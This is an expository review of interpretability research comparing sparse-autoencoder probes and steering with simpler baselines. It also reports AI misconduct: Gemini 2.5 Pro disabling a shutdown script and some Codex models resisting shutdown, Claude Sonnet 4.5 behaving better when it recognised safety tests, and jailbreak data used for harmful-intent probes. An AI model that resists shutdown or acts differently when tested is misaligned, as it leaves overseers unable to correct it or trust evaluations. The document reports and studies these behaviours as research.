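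Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. The win rate dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens, so more than half of the wins had come from using a weak baseline.

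In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a practical task, recognising prompts with harmful intent. Their training data included four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The test used other datasets and two new jailbreaks. They expected a probe with only a few features to perform better on the new data, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

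An ordinary linear probe did better on the new data than probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, scoring about 0.999. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem is that an SAE discards information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, although the two scored almost equally on familiar data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, a probe using only a few features wouldn't work well even with a perfect SAE.

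A year later, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found the same tie on eight text-classification datasets, where SAE probes and ordinary probes both averaged 92.21. A third method did better than both. It also uses a feature dictionary, but it solves for the best combination of features for each input instead of relying on the SAE's one-step estimate. So SAE probes may have failed to beat ordinary probes partly because of how SAEs compute feature strengths, rather than because they use a dictionary.

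### Steering towards a chosen concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring up a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept had a matching feature. The models answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed them towards the concept. A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

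score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well just by making the model repeat the concept's name.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. The figures below are averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
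|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting beat the other methods by a wide margin in the steering test. In the detection test, counting words did about as well as the best-chosen SAE features, even though it requires no access to the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Hase and colleagues found a similar gap between locating a fact and editing it.

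Prompting benefits from the great effort developers put into training models to follow instructions. The comparison should include this advantage, since an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour has it too. The comparison may still be unfair to SAEs, because their labels describe the text on which a feature is active, and that may be a poor guide to what the feature does to the output. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

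A simpler method also did better at steering a model towards a chosen language. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which a difference between average activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, though, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

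### Can better feature selection rescue steering?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench's steering tests used the wrong features. They distinguished features that detect something in the input from features that affect the output. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly made the model write "school school school". Turning up a feature for hair in a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

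To find the second kind, they turn a feature up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the feature's own words become. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 on this test raised their AxBench results for Gemma-2-9B:

| AxBench steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
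| SAE, filtered features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct when compared with AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other, so a large part of the improvement came from something else in their set-up. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. In a separate test on randomly chosen features, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filter helps engineers who can choose among many features, but not those who need a particular concept whose feature doesn't steer the model.

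Other selection methods have had mixed results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the average steering score on a small Qwen model from 0.171 to 0.399. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge features from descriptions of what activates them and how they affect the output. Averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs on Gemma-2-2B, this did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the filter of Arad and colleagues, which implies that the older filter did slightly worse than no filter in this test.

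Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they concede in the text that SAEs still don't compete with prompting. The new labels made prompting work better too. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in products.

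*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, May 2026) describes two features that both seem to stand for "green". When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Red" if the researchers suppressed the first feature but still answered "Green" if they suppressed the second. The second feature feeds into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as those used in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the hex value of green.

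They then tested this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. The score is:

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5. Given only the usual information (the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes), Opus scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. Adding the list of later features improved its score to 0.355. The method therefore helps modestly, but ten groups is a small test, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary work.

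These replies show that SAEs can steer better than AxBench suggested, but none of them overturns its main result. An engineer who already knows which concept to add should still start with a prompt.

### Finding something nobody asked about

The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that this explains most of the disagreement about SAEs, because the negative results concern known concepts and the positive ones mostly concern discovering unknown ones.

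While preparing data for the DeepMind experiment, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts surprisingly well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before training any final probes, so the linear probe that later outperformed the SAE was trained on data the SAE had helped clean.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. One feature did not match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and the sentences where they differed were often in fact ungrammatical. About 25% of a sample had wrong labels, according to a majority vote of three language models. Another feature revealed a simple flaw in a dataset for telling human from AI writing. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones.

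But ordinary probes could also find both problems. The grammar probe's disagreements with the labels pointed to many of the same errors, and running the other probe on a large collection of text showed that it responded mostly to punctuation. SAEs still have the advantage of immediately readable labels, and the grammar feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the wrongly labelled sentences.

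SHIFT removed gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. This makes the task a weaker test of SAEs, although deleting words only helps someone who already knows that gender is the problem.

SAEs may not even find the model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, it compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values. The trained SAEs were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing them in 20 of 30. Training clearly helps, but an SAE can score fairly well without having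 learned much of its dictionary.

### Why a correct description may not help

A true description of a mechanism may still leave out too much. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspects that models combine some clear structure, which researchers can describe, with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. An explanation that covers only the clear structure can predict badly on unusual inputs. An ordinary probe, trained on the full activations, may do better on these inputs if it has captured the rules of thumb too.

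The behaviour may also be easy to change without the explanation, as emergent misalignment was. Ordinary training reduces a model's error without anyone specifying the mechanism, so an engineer who can provide examples of the desired behaviour doesn't need to know how the model will produce it.

Simpler methods can also save money and time. In AxBench, each synthetic example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 training examples for one concept cost less than a cent. An engineer can make a detector for one concept almost immediately, while a good SAE takes a large training run and then needs labels for thousands of features. A useful attribution graph takes four to eight hours of skilled work, which is worthwhile if each wrong guess means another expensive training run, but not if it only means writing a new prompt.

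For the same reasons, understanding a model's internal mechanisms should help more when nobody can write examples of the right behaviour, when testing is slow or expensive, or when the obvious fix would hide a fault without removing it.

### Should researchers start from a problem?

These results led Google DeepMind's team to change its research strategy. It gave SAE research lower priority after its own tests, and in December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, recommending that researchers pick a concrete problem, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on a "proxy task". A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that stands in for a later goal, such as detecting deception in more capable models.

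The team's best argument comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 getting SAEs to rebuild activations more accurately. It succeeded, but nobody could say how much accuracy was enough or what it would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, and that things changed when the team asked what it could do with the technique.

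The main success story is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ability to recognise safety tests had brought its measured rate of misalignment down to 0%. According to Nanda, Anthropic took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it, which raised the rate to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on using them to find cleaner directions. The DeepMind team notes that the subtracted vector might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, but doesn't think this explains the result.

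A second example required no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished its maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied. In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

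Critics reply that important discoveries are hard to plan this way. One commenter on the essay asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had formulated them. The work on induction heads partly supports this argument, since it influenced later architectures even though researchers didn't do it for that purpose. The DeepMind team aims to limit exploration to two weeks, and such a limit might have ended the induction heads project early.

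The other criticism is that proxies diverge from the goals they stand for. The DeepMind team itself notes that a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss strategic deception. The team recommends checking regularly for such failures, but this is difficult when the real goal concerns models that don't exist yet. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that pursuing a metric draws researchers away from understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report and doesn't show which part of an activation led to its description.

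The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The DeepMind team wants some of the field to continue basic science, though its members disagree about how much. Nanda is more pessimistic about the field's most ambitious vision, which he described in an interview with Wiblin as probably dead. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, usually explores first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. So the Sonnet result is strong evidence for trying simple methods, but weaker evidence for letting a proxy task guide the research.

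The practical advice is clearly right for someone with a faulty model, because trying a prompt or a probe takes little time and shows whether anything more elaborate is necessary. The critics' argument is mainly about what researchers should study over many years. Benchmarks like AxBench can't settle that, because they measure only what today's tools can do.

### Influence on other research

Interpretability research looks more useful when judged by citations than by benchmarks. In 2024 Marius Mosbach and colleagues examined papers published from 2018 to 2023 at two leading language-processing conferences and surveyed 138 researchers. Work on interpretability and analysis was well cited outside its own area, and many new methods built on its findings. But the most influential papers on other subjects cited these findings without being driven by them. The study covered interpretability and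 analysis in general, not just mechanistic work.

Citation counts can therefore overstate influence. For example, someone counting citations would attribute Canon layers to research on induction heads, although the design draws at least as much on other experiments.

Barez and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Orgad and others among recent calls for interpretability research to make testable, reproducible claims and become more useful for evaluating and applying models.

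### The failures nobody writes up

All of this evidence comes from published work, which probably makes interpretability look more useful than it is. A team that studies a model's internals, finds nothing useful and then fixes the fault by retraining has little reason to write a paper about it. A company may also prefer not to describe the fault.

The SAE literature shows signs of this. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers with negative results on practical tasks, despite the large amount of work on SAEs. DeepMind released its own negative results as informal notes because the team didn't think they would make a good paper. AxBench did become a full paper, but it also introduced a new method, ReFT-r1, that did well.

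Weak baselines can create the same bias within a single project. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had hoped SAEs would outperform other methods, say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they tried hard to find a good alternative. A team that stopped looking sooner would have had a positive result to publish, and readers could not easily have told that it depended on a weak baseline.

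The bias can also favor simpler methods, because a paper showing that a famous method fails attracts attention. The negative results of 2025 were partly a response to high expectations. The studies also cluster around a few open models and SAE collections, especially Gemma 2, so they aren't fully independent. How often simpler methods win in published comparisons is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would win in an engineer's daily work.

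Shorter formats may make it easier to report failed repairs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which published the work on downstream connections, is meant for preliminary experiments and minor points that the team is unlikely to turn into papers. A one-page note of this kind could give the fault, the method, the baseline and the hours spent.
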